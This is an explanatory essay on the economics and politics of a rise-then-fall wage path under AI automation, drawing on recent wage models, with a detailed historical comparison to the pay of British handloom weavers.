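# Political stability during an AI transition if wages rise before they collapse

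## The question, and the terms it needs

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do. Over the long run, pay in industrial countries has risen with automation, though sometimes only after a delay longer than a working life. In several recent economic models of artificial intelligence, wages instead rise while machines take over part of human work, then collapse once machines have taken over most of it. Economists call this path hump-shaped; a plainer name is "rise-then-fall wage path."

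The question is how politics would change if most people did well out of AI for some years and then quickly lost much of their pay. Would they still trust their government? Would they turn against AI and those who profit from it? Could the government still keep AI safe? The nearest historical case is the British handloom weavers, who usually worked at home. Their trade flourished in the 1780s and 1790s but was wretchedly paid by the 1820s. Petitions, strikes, riots and demands for the vote accompanied the decline.

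Put as an argument, the worry has four steps:

1. Automation by AI raises average wages at first.
2. When AI can do most tasks, wages fall, and fall fast.
3. The fall costs governments public trust and brings organized opposition to AI.
4. The lost trust and the opposition change how well governments can control AI, at the time when AI is most powerful.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, comes closest to setting out this sequence in print. He expects AI to look like ordinary automation at first and to displace workers on a large scale perhaps five years later. He worries that while employment holds up and the economy grows, people who warned of a collapse will look wrong, and the measures they asked for will lose support shortly before they are needed.

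Each step depends on the ones above it, so the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single part. The word "change" in the last step is deliberately neutral because angry voters might push a government to control AI more tightly as easily as they might weaken it.

### The terms

A real wage is pay adjusted for prices, so it measures what the pay can buy. Money wages alone would mislead here, because prices changed a great deal during the long war the weavers lived through. A parliamentary committee of 1835 therefore measured the weavers' pay in food. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reproduce its finding that a handloom weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

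A piece rate is pay per item produced, which is how merchants paid handloom weavers. Suppose a merchant pays 10 shillings for a piece of cloth and a weaver finishes two pieces a week. If the merchant cuts the rate to 5 shillings, the weaver must finish four pieces to earn the same 20 shillings. Weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell, so a series of piece rates can exaggerate the drop in their income and leave out the extra hours.

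The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, as opposed to what owners of capital receive. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Pay can rise while the labor share falls, because the average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. In a hypothetical economy that produces $100,000 per worker and pays out 68% of it, the average wage is $68,000. If automation raises output to $150,000 per worker and cuts the share to 58%, the wage rises to $87,000. If output then doubles to $300,000 while the share drops to 20%, the wage falls to $60,000, which is lower than at the start even though output per worker has tripled.

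Legitimacy is the public's belief that a government has the right to rule and deserves to be obeyed. It differs from popularity, since a citizen who voted against the party in power but still pays taxes without being forced to is treating the government as legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of government agencies to the state's lasting claim to govern through rules and reasons. On that view, an agency that lets software refuse someone a benefit and cannot explain the refusal loses some of its authority, even if the decision was correct. Surveys rarely measure legitimacy itself. They measure trust in institutions or satisfaction with democracy, which can fall temporarily after a scandal without anyone doubting the state's right to rule.

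AI governance capacity is a government's ability to know what AI developers are building, to check it, and to make them follow its safety rules. Suppose a developer reports that it tested a new model for help with cyberattacks before release. A government with capacity hears about the model in time, can confirm that the developer ran the tests and reported the results accurately, and can delay the release if the results are bad. Specialists call the confirming step verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds the demanding condition that the checking must not compromise the AI system's security or expose the company's proprietary information. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, argues that governments need technical experts to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce them.

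Much of this capacity does not yet exist, so a wage collapse would come while it is still being built. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. It found that the framework's least developed parts were its measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies, and that much of the work was left to government. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI, through international coordination.

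### What supports each step

The claim that automation can raise average wages has the most data behind it. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation would still raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they examined. Their model assumes competitive markets and a standard formula for how capital and labor combine. Where the labor share falls because dominant firms use their market power, they expect wages to fall too. Their result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while particular trades collapse.

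Whether wages collapse at all depends on the assumptions of the economic model. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, human work consists of small tasks of differing complexity, and AI gradually takes on the more complex ones. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, AI eventually reaches it and becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do every task people can do. In the model, wages collapse before that point. If a large enough supply of harder tasks always remains, wages may rise forever. The scenarios of full automation in five and twenty years are assumptions, which Korinek and Suh chose to span a guess by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, models intellectual and physical work as separate sectors. Wages also rise and then fall in its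 main simulation, but Kording and Marinescu describe the effect of automation on wages as theoretically ambiguous.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put unemployment at only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems. This is serious evidence against a sudden loss of jobs, but weaker evidence against a fall in wages, because pay can fall even while employment grows. The number of handloom weavers in Britain was still growing between 1806 and 1820 while their real pay more than halved.

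The evidence on whether falling wages would lead to lost trust and backlash comes from related cases. Backlash here means organized political opposition to a technology or to those who profit from it, through votes, laws, protest or sabotage. The journalist Chris Dorrell recalls in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis of the early 2010s. Those economies were shrinking, however, while an economy transformed by AI would probably be growing. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, is closer to the subject and analyzes survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who see AI as replacing work, rather than creating it, are less satisfied with democracy,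 even after accounting for political views and social background. But most of these people have not suffered the loss they fear, and nobody can yet survey a population whose wages AI has cut in half.

Any estimate of how much economic damage would turn unease into backlash is a guess. The Free Systems essay puts the trigger at a rise of two percentage points in unemployment, together with a widely believed story that AI is to blame, and its author calls the number arbitrary. Reactions would also differ among workers. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorts workers by what they value in a job. Those it classes as "transactional" are the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system, and in Britain they are more likely than workers with intrinsic motives to want existing institutions dismantled. Political conflict may also start before the economic damage. *Meeting the Coming Wave*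 (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, questions the older view that conflict over automation starts only after jobs or wages have gone, since parties can also fight over training, investment and how employers adopt the technology.

The last step, from backlash to a change in AI governance capacity, is conjecture, though a plausible one. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse as AI closes in on the full range of human tasks, so the systems that cut wages are also the most capable ones, and presumably the hardest to supervise. If wages fell earlier, because automation had outrun investment in new capital, this link would be weaker, since AI still could not do many tasks. Falling wages could also reduce governance capacity by cutting tax revenue. Taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, by Dorrell's figure, and a government that loses that income has less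 to spend on everything, including inspectors. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

### Britain in the weavers' time

The British case provides historical records to compare with an argument about AI that rests mostly on reasoning. In the late eighteenth century, cotton weaving was a cottage industry in which a merchant supplied the yarn, a family wove it at home, and the merchant paid for the finished cloth. The work took little training and little money to start. The industry was held back by a shortage of yarn. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that powered machines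 had cut this to 300 by about 1795. Spinning factories then produced large amounts of cheap yarn, and merchants needed weavers because there was not yet a good machine for weaving it. Cotton grew from about 1% of British national output in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–1813. Factories later began weaving with power looms, driven by water or steam, but weavers' pay had already started to fall while these looms were still rare.

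For most of this time Britain was at war with France, from 1793 until the battle of Waterloo in 1815, with one short break. The fighting disturbed food prices and overseas trade, so weavers' living standards rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to looms. The example of the French Revolution also made ministers quick to suspect revolt in any large gathering of workers.

Few of those workers had a vote. Acemoglu and Johnson put the share of British men who could vote before 1832 at under 10%, while Philip Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, gives about 11% for the United Kingdom as a whole. Such estimates can differ slightly because some men could vote in several places and appear in the records more than once, a problem that Martin Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, describes for the registers of the following decades. The rules varied from town to town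 and generally favored men with property. *A balancing Act?*, a chapter on the old electoral system, counts 389 constituencies returning 658 members. Yet Manchester, the center of the cotton trade, had no member of its own, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*

The Reform Act of 1832 raised the share of men with a vote to about 18%, by Salmon's figures, but its new qualifications shut out most workers. For every three men who gained a vote in the boroughs, at least one lost his. Workers also lacked the legal right to bargain collectively, so a weaver with a grievance over pay could do little more than petition Parliament or join a protest.

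Economists writing about AI often cite the weavers because their trade gained from one wave of machines and suffered from the next, within a lifetime, while parliamentary committees recorded evidence. Acemoglu and Johnson think the collapse in the weavers' pay helped to change David Ricardo's mind about machinery. Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting much of that, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work then done by people, nobody would need to hire anyone.

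The spinning machines that caused the boom for cottage weavers also put other people out of work in the same years. Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology*, which presents research by the historian Benjamin Schneider, describes women in farming parishes who had spun yarn at home when there was no work in the fields, and who had nothing to replace the spinning once the machines arrived.

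The weavers' case differs from AI in at least two ways. The weavers were a single trade, while AI affects many occupations at once. Their decline also took decades, while Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario reaches full automation in five years.

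## Why automation can raise wages first and cut them later

When a machine takes over a task, it both lowers and raises the demand for labor. The people who used to do the task must compete for the remaining work, which pushes pay down. Economists call this the displacement effect. The machine also does the task more cheaply or on a larger scale, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that machines cannot yet do. This pushes pay up and is called the productivity effect. The spinning machines of the late eighteenth century had both effects, taking work from women who spun at home and creating a shortage of weavers.

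Wages may collapse late because the balance between the two effects shifts as automation spreads. When machines do a tenth of the work, the people they displace can spread out over the other nine tenths, but once machines do nine tenths, everyone crowds into the last tenth. Korinek and Suh used this idea to build a model that gives a wage for every level of automation. Several later models build on theirs or change one of its assumptions and produce different results.

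### Tasks in order of difficulty

Korinek and Suh's model divides work into tasks far smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces. Korinek and Suh assume that the list of these small tasks never changes and that a new occupation only combines old tasks in a new way. People who write prompts for AI systems define what they want, draft, read and judge the result, all of which people did before AI. Other economists, who divide work into larger units, observe that technology keeps creating new tasks for people. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages cannot recover through new tasks because the list is fixed.

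The model then ranks the tasks by how hard they are for a machine, and the preferred measure is the amount of computation a machine needs. Adding a column of figures takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, although people do it without thinking. At any moment, machines can do every task below some threshold in the ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has done. Φ (phi) is the share of all tasks below the threshold.

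One unit of capital does the same work as one worker in a task that machines can do. Substituting one task for another is harder, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily it can be done. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital that reads scans in seconds still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

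Firms put capital to work on the tasks below the threshold and people on the tasks above it. Total output, equation 4 in the paper, is then:

Y = A × [ K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of technology. The first term in the brackets represents machines and the second represents people. When σ is below 1, the exponents on K and L are negative, so the scarcer input dominates the sum and output depends mostly on it.

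In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which gives the wage:

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

In the wage formula, automation raises Y, which raises the wage (the productivity effect). It also shrinks 1−Φ, the share of tasks that only people can do, which lowers the wage (the displacement effect).

Both formulas hold only while each automated task has more capital working on it than each human task has labor. Once that stops being true, firms no longer care whether they use a person or a machine for the next piece of work. A worker then earns A, the same as a unit of capital, and further automation doesn't change wages.

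### An example with ten units of capital per worker

Korinek and Suh illustrate the model with an economy that has ten units of capital for each worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, so that tasks replace one another very badly. With A and L set at 1, the formulas shrink to:

Y = [ Φ^5 / 10,000 + (1−Φ)^5 ]^(−1/4)

w = [ Y × (1−Φ) ]^5

Before any automation, output and the wage both equal 1. As machines take over more tasks, the formulas give this path:

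| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital on each automated task | Labor on each human task | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

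The wage peaks at about 6.8, when machines can do 82% of tasks. By 91%, it has fallen 85%, back to its starting level of 1. If machines took over five percentage points of tasks each year, wages would rise for more than sixteen years and then lose all of that gain in less than two. The economy does not shrink while wages fall. Output per worker is 28% higher at the bottom than when machines could do 83% of tasks, and owners of capital receive nearly all of it.

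The capital and labor columns show why wages peak before full automation. At 80% automation, each automated task has 12.5 units of capital, while each human task has only 5 units of labor. Human work is the bottleneck, so wages are high. At 90%, the figures are 11.1 and 10, and the bottleneck has nearly gone. Automating another task then adds very little to output, because machines would do only slightly more of it than people already do.

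The formula also gives the size of each effect. When 80% of tasks are automated, the productivity effect raises the wage at a rate of about 28% for each further percentage point, while displacement lowers it at a rate of 25%. At 90%, the productivity effect falls to 3% and displacement rises to 50%. Displacement grows because each percentage point becomes a larger share of the work that only people can do. One point is a fiftieth of that work when half of all tasks remain and a tenth when 10% remain.

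Wages fall more gently in another of Korinek and Suh's examples, an economy with one unit of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5. The formula gives a peak wage of about 1.5 at 29% automation and a return to 1 at 50%, a loss of less than a third over a longer stretch of automation. Plentiful capital and strong complementarity make the rise longer and higher, and the fall steeper. The steep example does not describe an actual economy, since its workers still receive 84% of all income at the peak, far more than American workers do.

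### The race between automation and investment

The example's least realistic assumption is a fixed amount of capital. Automation raises the return on capital, so owners invest, and the new capital makes human work the scarce input again. With unlimited capital, the wage in the example would be (1−Φ)^(−1.25). At 50% automation the wage would be 2.4, the same as with ten units of capital. It would be 7.5 instead of 6.6 at 80% automation, and 17.8 instead of 1.6 at 90%.

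Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital. Korinek and Suh work out the long-run outcomes, first assuming that some human tasks always remain. In that case, wages collapse if human tasks disappear faster than capital accumulates. With the parameter values in their simulations, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, so wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks every year. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever, but a shortage of capital slows their growth. Below 9%, wages also grow forever, and faster automation would make them grow faster. These percentages follow from assumptions about saving and technology, so they are not estimates of real thresholds.

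If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving prevents the collapse. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage must lie between two paths. On the lower path, capital never grows, and the wage rises and then falls as in the example. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly, and the wage rises until machines take over the last task, then drops at once to A. Faster investment postpones the fall but makes it more abrupt.

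Their four simulations start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of these small tasks and workers receive 66% of income:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace, with a small decline in the labor share.
- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output afterwards grows by 18% a year.
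- If machines can do everything after five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- In the fourth simulation a burst of automation takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year case. Around the ninth year the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages start to rise.

How far wages fall depends on the starting point. In the example with ten units of capital, the wage ends where it began, but in the simulations it ends lower because people already benefit from a good deal of automation at the start. Under the wage formula, their wage is 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of about 64%.

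Extensions to the model affect wages in different ways. When production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals, capital cannot grow without limit, and wages eventually fall even if a long tail of human tasks remains. With a tenth of output going to such a resource, wages in the business-as-usual simulation peak after about ten years. Automated research could instead raise wages. If AI speeds up technological progress, it raises A, and with it the pay of workers who earn only what a machine earns. Wages could then recover after a collapse, and in the model they eventually grow without limit.

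In one extension of the model, workers differ in skill. Each worker's pay falls to the machine level when the automation threshold passes the hardest task that worker can do, while workers above the threshold earn more than before. Wages therefore collapse at different times for different people, and those with the most training have the most to lose. In another extension, computer chips are scarce, and wages can fall before they rise. When a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, wages fall while new chips gradually replace the people doing those tasks, then rise once the last person has moved to other work.

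### Workers who move into physical jobs

Korinek and Suh's main model places every task on a single scale of difficulty. Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* instead divides work into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people could do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that needs somebody on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thinking they take. AI can take over all of the intelligence sector. The price of robots has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI, so people keep working in the physical sector, and the workers AI displaces move there.

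As more people move into physical jobs, each of them adds less output, which lowers wages across the economy because workers can move freely between sectors. But cheap and plentiful intelligence also makes physical work more valuable, as better diagnosis makes a surgeon's time worth more. In the paper's baseline model, wages rise as long as automation raises total output by a larger percentage than it raises the share of workers in physical jobs. Suppose automation raises output by 10%. If the share of workers in physical jobs goes from 30% to 32%, an increase of about 7%, wages rise. If it goes to 36%, an increase of 20%, wages fall.

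The rise and fall of wages in Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could not take all their parameters from data. They chose two, the weight of machines in physical production and the weight of the physical sector in the economy, to illustrate a hump-shaped path. When they raise the weight of the physical sector from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. Doubling the capital in the physical sector makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher.

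The outcome also depends heavily on how easily virtual products can replace physical ones. After full automation of intelligence work, wages are higher than with no automation if the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is 0.5, but much lower if it is 0.9. Online courses that replaced classrooms, or remote monitoring that replaced nurses' visits, would move an economy toward the lower-wage case by reducing demand for the jobs that displaced workers had moved into.

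The baseline also holds the stock of AI capital fixed while AI spreads into more tasks. Kording and Marinescu then let that stock grow while AI takes over all intelligence work within five years. If the stock doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time afterwards. If it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but still never drop. At this slower rate, however, wages do fall if physical and virtual products substitute for each other easily, with an elasticity of 1.33. They decline before automation is complete and then slowly recover.

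The result that fast growth in AI prevents the fall in wages is a serious challenge to the idea of a late collapse. A fixed stock of AI is hard to assume while companies are adding computing power so quickly. But fast growth protects workers only as long as humans do the physical work. If robots learned to do that work cheaply too, displaced workers would have no second sector to move to, and the economy would look more like Korinek and Suh's.

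### Results that point away from a collapse

Autor and Kausik also prove that, for any amount of capital per worker, there is one labor share at which the average wage is highest. More automation can raise the average wage only in an economy whose labor share is above that level. All twelve countries in their data are above it. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share raises the average wage by about 2.4%. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they calculate that workers lost about 6% of their wage growth as a result.

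The American estimate rests on 66 years of data. The other countries have at most 27 years each, so Autor and Kausik pooled their data, and the resulting estimate is much less precise. Even a perfect estimate would describe only a small change from present conditions, with workers still receiving more than half of income. The estimates give good reason to expect the next stretch of automation to raise average wages, but they are weak evidence about an economy in which AI can do nearly everything. They are therefore consistent with Korinek and Suh's argument.

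Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. The two terms of its wage equation correspond to the productivity effect and the displacement effect. In the model, AI raises wages unless it can replace labor far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are based on past machines, and the worry about advanced AI is that it would replace people more easily.

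Restrepo (2025) challenges this more directly in *We Won't be Missed*, accepting that AGI will arrive but still expecting no general impoverishment of workers. In this model, every kind of work takes some amount of computing power to do as well as a person, and AGI makes that amount finite for all work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to expand for growth to continue. Food production and energy are plausible bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality are plausibly supplementary. As computing power grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

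Wages then level off at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. If $40 of computing could do an hour of an accountant's work, no accountant could earn more than $40 an hour, however rich the economy became. Growth comes from adding computing power, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo compares a human brain, which performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, with computing capacity that might one day reach 10^54.

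Restrepo also proves that total wages can never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before, they would earn the old wage. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the move cannot raise it, and the workers must therefore add at least the old wage to the AI economy. The proof requires that computing power and human skill be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to bid against the AI economy for them, and the argument would fail.

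Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, and in the example with ten units of capital, the wage after the collapse also equals the wage before any automation. The wage is higher in between because partial automation makes the remaining human work scarce, and this scarcity premium disappears when the scarcity ends. Today's workers already receive part of such a premium, so a guarantee that pay will not fall below its pre-automation level offers them little protection. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter. They doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and they add that automation has historically cut wages when it took over a group's most expert tasks.

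How quickly and smoothly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly, because firms automate each kind of work only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile. If the limit is know-how, firms have computing power to spare and automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Wages then jump up and down, and workers with a given skill see their wages drop suddenly when firms automate the last task that uses it.

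Thompson and colleagues see reasons to expect a shortage of computing power. Annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this. Their gains between 2014 and 2023 were equal to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used to train language models. The future path is therefore uncertain, and Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of computing power to delay the automation of some tasks and a lack of know-how to delay others.

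In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI improves by learning from the data that work produces, so workers help to automate their own tasks. When tasks are complements, wages in this model also rise at first and then stall, because productivity gains and losses of work end up cancelling each other. When tasks substitute for one another easily enough, wages grow without limit, because data accumulate in a few heavily automated tasks and the rest stay human. Easy substitution therefore helps workers in this model but hurts them in Kording and Marinescu's. The results differ because in *Data-Driven Automation* the pattern of production determines which tasks AI learns next.

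Labor income might also fall without a fall in average wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one core task needs a person. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer such jobs exist, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A government that tracked only the average wage of employed people would miss the loss. In the paper's model, workers' savings also fund part of the investment in automation, so automation that cuts labor income too quickly can undermine its own funding until machines earn enough for their owners to finance the next ones.

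### The assumption that decides

Nearly all of these models contain both effects, and most allow wages to rise during early automation. Whether wages then collapse or keep growing depends on how much work a model assumes only people will still be able to do, and on whether that work shrinks more slowly than capital grows. Restrepo's guarantee could soften a collapse, but it fails when land or energy is scarce. The fast-growing AI in Kording and Marinescu's model could also soften one, but wages rise there only if people keep doing the physical work.

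Nobody has measured how much work only people will be able to do. Korinek and Suh give one reason to think it will run out. The human brain has finite computing capacity, so the tasks people can do must also be limited. They also suggest that some tasks would remain because societies may prefer human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do those jobs. Any estimate of how many jobs would survive for that reason is a guess.

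Rising wages do not show whether a collapse or a boom will follow. In the example with an elasticity of 0.2, the wage at 50% automation is 2.4 both with fixed capital, which leads to a collapse, and with unlimited capital, which leads to a boom. Kording and Marinescu suggest a more useful sign, the share of workers in physical jobs, which statistical offices can track. In their model, wages cannot fall unless that share is rising. A rising share would not prove that a fall was coming, since wages can also grow while workers move into physical jobs, but a stable or falling share would be evidence that the decline had not begun.

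## What handloom weavers earned from 1770 to 1860, and why their pay fell

British handloom weavers' pay rose and then collapsed, as wages do in the models. Nobody kept a continuous record of their earnings at the time, so historians have pieced one together from price lists, diaries and evidence weavers and merchants gave to Parliament. Historians agree that pay collapsed, but they agree less about when the good years were and how much of the collapse the power loom caused. The figures are in old British money, in which 12 pence made a shilling and 20 shillings made a pound.

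### How historians work out what a weaver earned

One way to estimate weavers' earnings is to collect what people in the trade reported as a week's pay. The statistician George Henry Wood used such reports for a yearly series, published in 1910, that begins in 1806. In 1998 the economic historian Charles Feinstein used earlier figures to extend it back to 1770. Reports of weekly pay describe either a "good" weaver or an "ordinary" one, and the choice matters because pay varied greatly with skill and effort.

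The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, instead estimates weavers' pay from cloth prices. He starts with the merchant's selling price for a piece of cloth and subtracts the cost of the yarn and the merchant's own costs and income, which leaves the weaver's pay for that piece.

To work out weekly pay, Allen also needs the number of pieces a weaver finished in a week. A standard piece of cotton cloth for printing was 29 yards long and had 84 crosswise threads to the inch, so weaving it took 87,696 passes of the shuttle, called picks. A good weaver managed 100 picks a minute but spent about a third of the day setting up the loom and mending broken threads, and so averaged 65 over the day. At that speed a piece took about 22 hours. Allen assumes that weavers worked nine and a half hours a day, five days a week, because they commonly took Monday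 off as well as Sunday. That gives a little over two pieces a week.

Allen's method can show how a change in a price would affect pay. Its weakness is that it calculates the weaver's pay as the small amount left after a large subtraction. In 1800–1814 the average piece sold for 279 pence and contained 189 pence worth of yarn. Allen had to estimate some of the yarn prices from those of other grades, and a 10% error in them would change a weaver's weekly pay by about 40 pence.

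Merchants' lists record piece rates well, but piece rates alone don't show what weavers earned. Bythell (1969), in *The Handloom Weavers*, points out that they would do so only if output differed little between workers and over time, and in cotton weaving it differed enormously. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat a common view that weavers worked four days a week in the good years, and by the 1830s perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day for six days. Because of the extra hours, the fall in weekly earnings understates the fall in hourly pay. Suppose a weaver worked Allen's 47.5 hours a week for Wood's 240 pence in 1806, and 84 hours for Wood's 75 pence in 1830. Weekly pay would have fallen by 69%, and hourly pay by 82%.

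The length of a piece could also change. Sydney Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, notes frequent complaints that merchants were handing out longer warps (the lengthwise threads on the loom) for the same money. Better handlooms, on the other hand, let weavers produce more. The most alert weavers left for other jobs, and people whom hardly anyone else would hire took up weaving, so some of the fall in average pay reflects a change in who was weaving.

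Much of the evidence comes from people who wanted something from Parliament. Hickson, a government commissioner in the 1830s, complained that weavers hid their other sources of income for fear of weakening their case for official help. Their supporters also exaggerated, perhaps by accident. According to UK Parliament's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the record of a Commons debate in July 1835, the member John Maxwell said that a weaver's pay in 1797 had bought 281 pounds of flour. The committee's own table gives 100 pounds of flour for those years, and 281 is its average over four foods. But the main finding, that weavers' pay fell, does not depend on their word. Merchants' price lists show the same decline, and the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found witnesses to the weavers' poverty who had no sympathy for them.

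### The rise and the fall

The weavers' pay for 1806, 1820 and 1830 comes from Wood's series, and their pay for earlier years comes from the 1835 committee's figures for Bolton, a weaving town near Manchester. The laborer's wage in the table is six times the economic historian Gregory Clark's average day wage for a builder's helper in that decade.

| Period | Weaver's weekly pay | Building laborer's weekly pay | Weaver's pay compared with the laborer's |
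|---|---|---|---|
| About 1770 | similar to a laborer's | 91 pence | about equal |
| 1797–1804 (Bolton) | 320 pence | 107 to 143 pence | two to three times |
| 1806 | 240 pence | 143 pence | 1.7 times |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 162 pence | 0.6 times |
| 1830 | 75 pence | 168 pence | less than half |
| About 1850 | a fraction of a laborer's | 181 pence | a quarter to a third |

The entries for 1770 and 1850 are Allen's comparisons. Allen also puts a weaver's pay in the best years at two or three times a laborer's, which fits the Bolton figures. The average premium was smaller. Allen calculates that the typical piece in 1800–1814 would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279 if weavers had earned only a laborer's wage. At two pieces a week, that is a premium of roughly 63 pence.

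Historians date the weavers' good years differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put them between about 1780 and 1800, Chapman between 1788 and the end of the century, and Allen, following the Hammonds, between 1793 and 1814. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good. Rates for fine cloth peaked around 1800, but weavers went on earning more than laborers for another decade or so. The rest arises because weavers of different cloths prospered at different times, so the boom has no single end date. Allen finds that weavers of coarse cloth earned well around 1780 but no more than laborers by the end of that decade. Chapman quotes Rowbottom, an Oldham diarist, who wrote in 1793 that weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life. A Bolton manufacturer recalled in 1834 that muslin weaving had been "the trade of a gentleman" in 1793, when weavers delivered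 their cloth in top boots and ruffled shirts and sometimes took a coach.

The 1835 committee's food table gives the weight of flour or oatmeal that a whole week's pay in Bolton would buy, and an average for flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Chapman reproduces part of the table, and the German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz reproduces a different part in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*.

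| Years | Weekly pay | Flour (pounds) | Oatmeal (pounds) | Average of four foods (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 100 | 142 | 281 |
| 1804–1811 | 20s 0d | 79 | 115 | 238 |
| 1811–1818 | 14s 7d | 60 | 79 | 131 |
| 1818–1825 | 8s 9d | 48 | 64 | 108 |
| 1825–1832 | 6s 4d | 38 | 48 | 83 |

Acemoglu and Johnson print 103 where Chapman has 108, which makes little difference. The last column is a larger problem because it mostly follows the price of potatoes. A shilling bought far more pounds of potatoes than of anything else, so potatoes make up about three quarters of the weight in 1797–1804. Between the first period and the last, the weavers' money pay fell by 76%. Cheaper food made up for a little of this, but their pay still bought 62% less flour, 66% less oatmeal and, by the four-food average, 70% less food.

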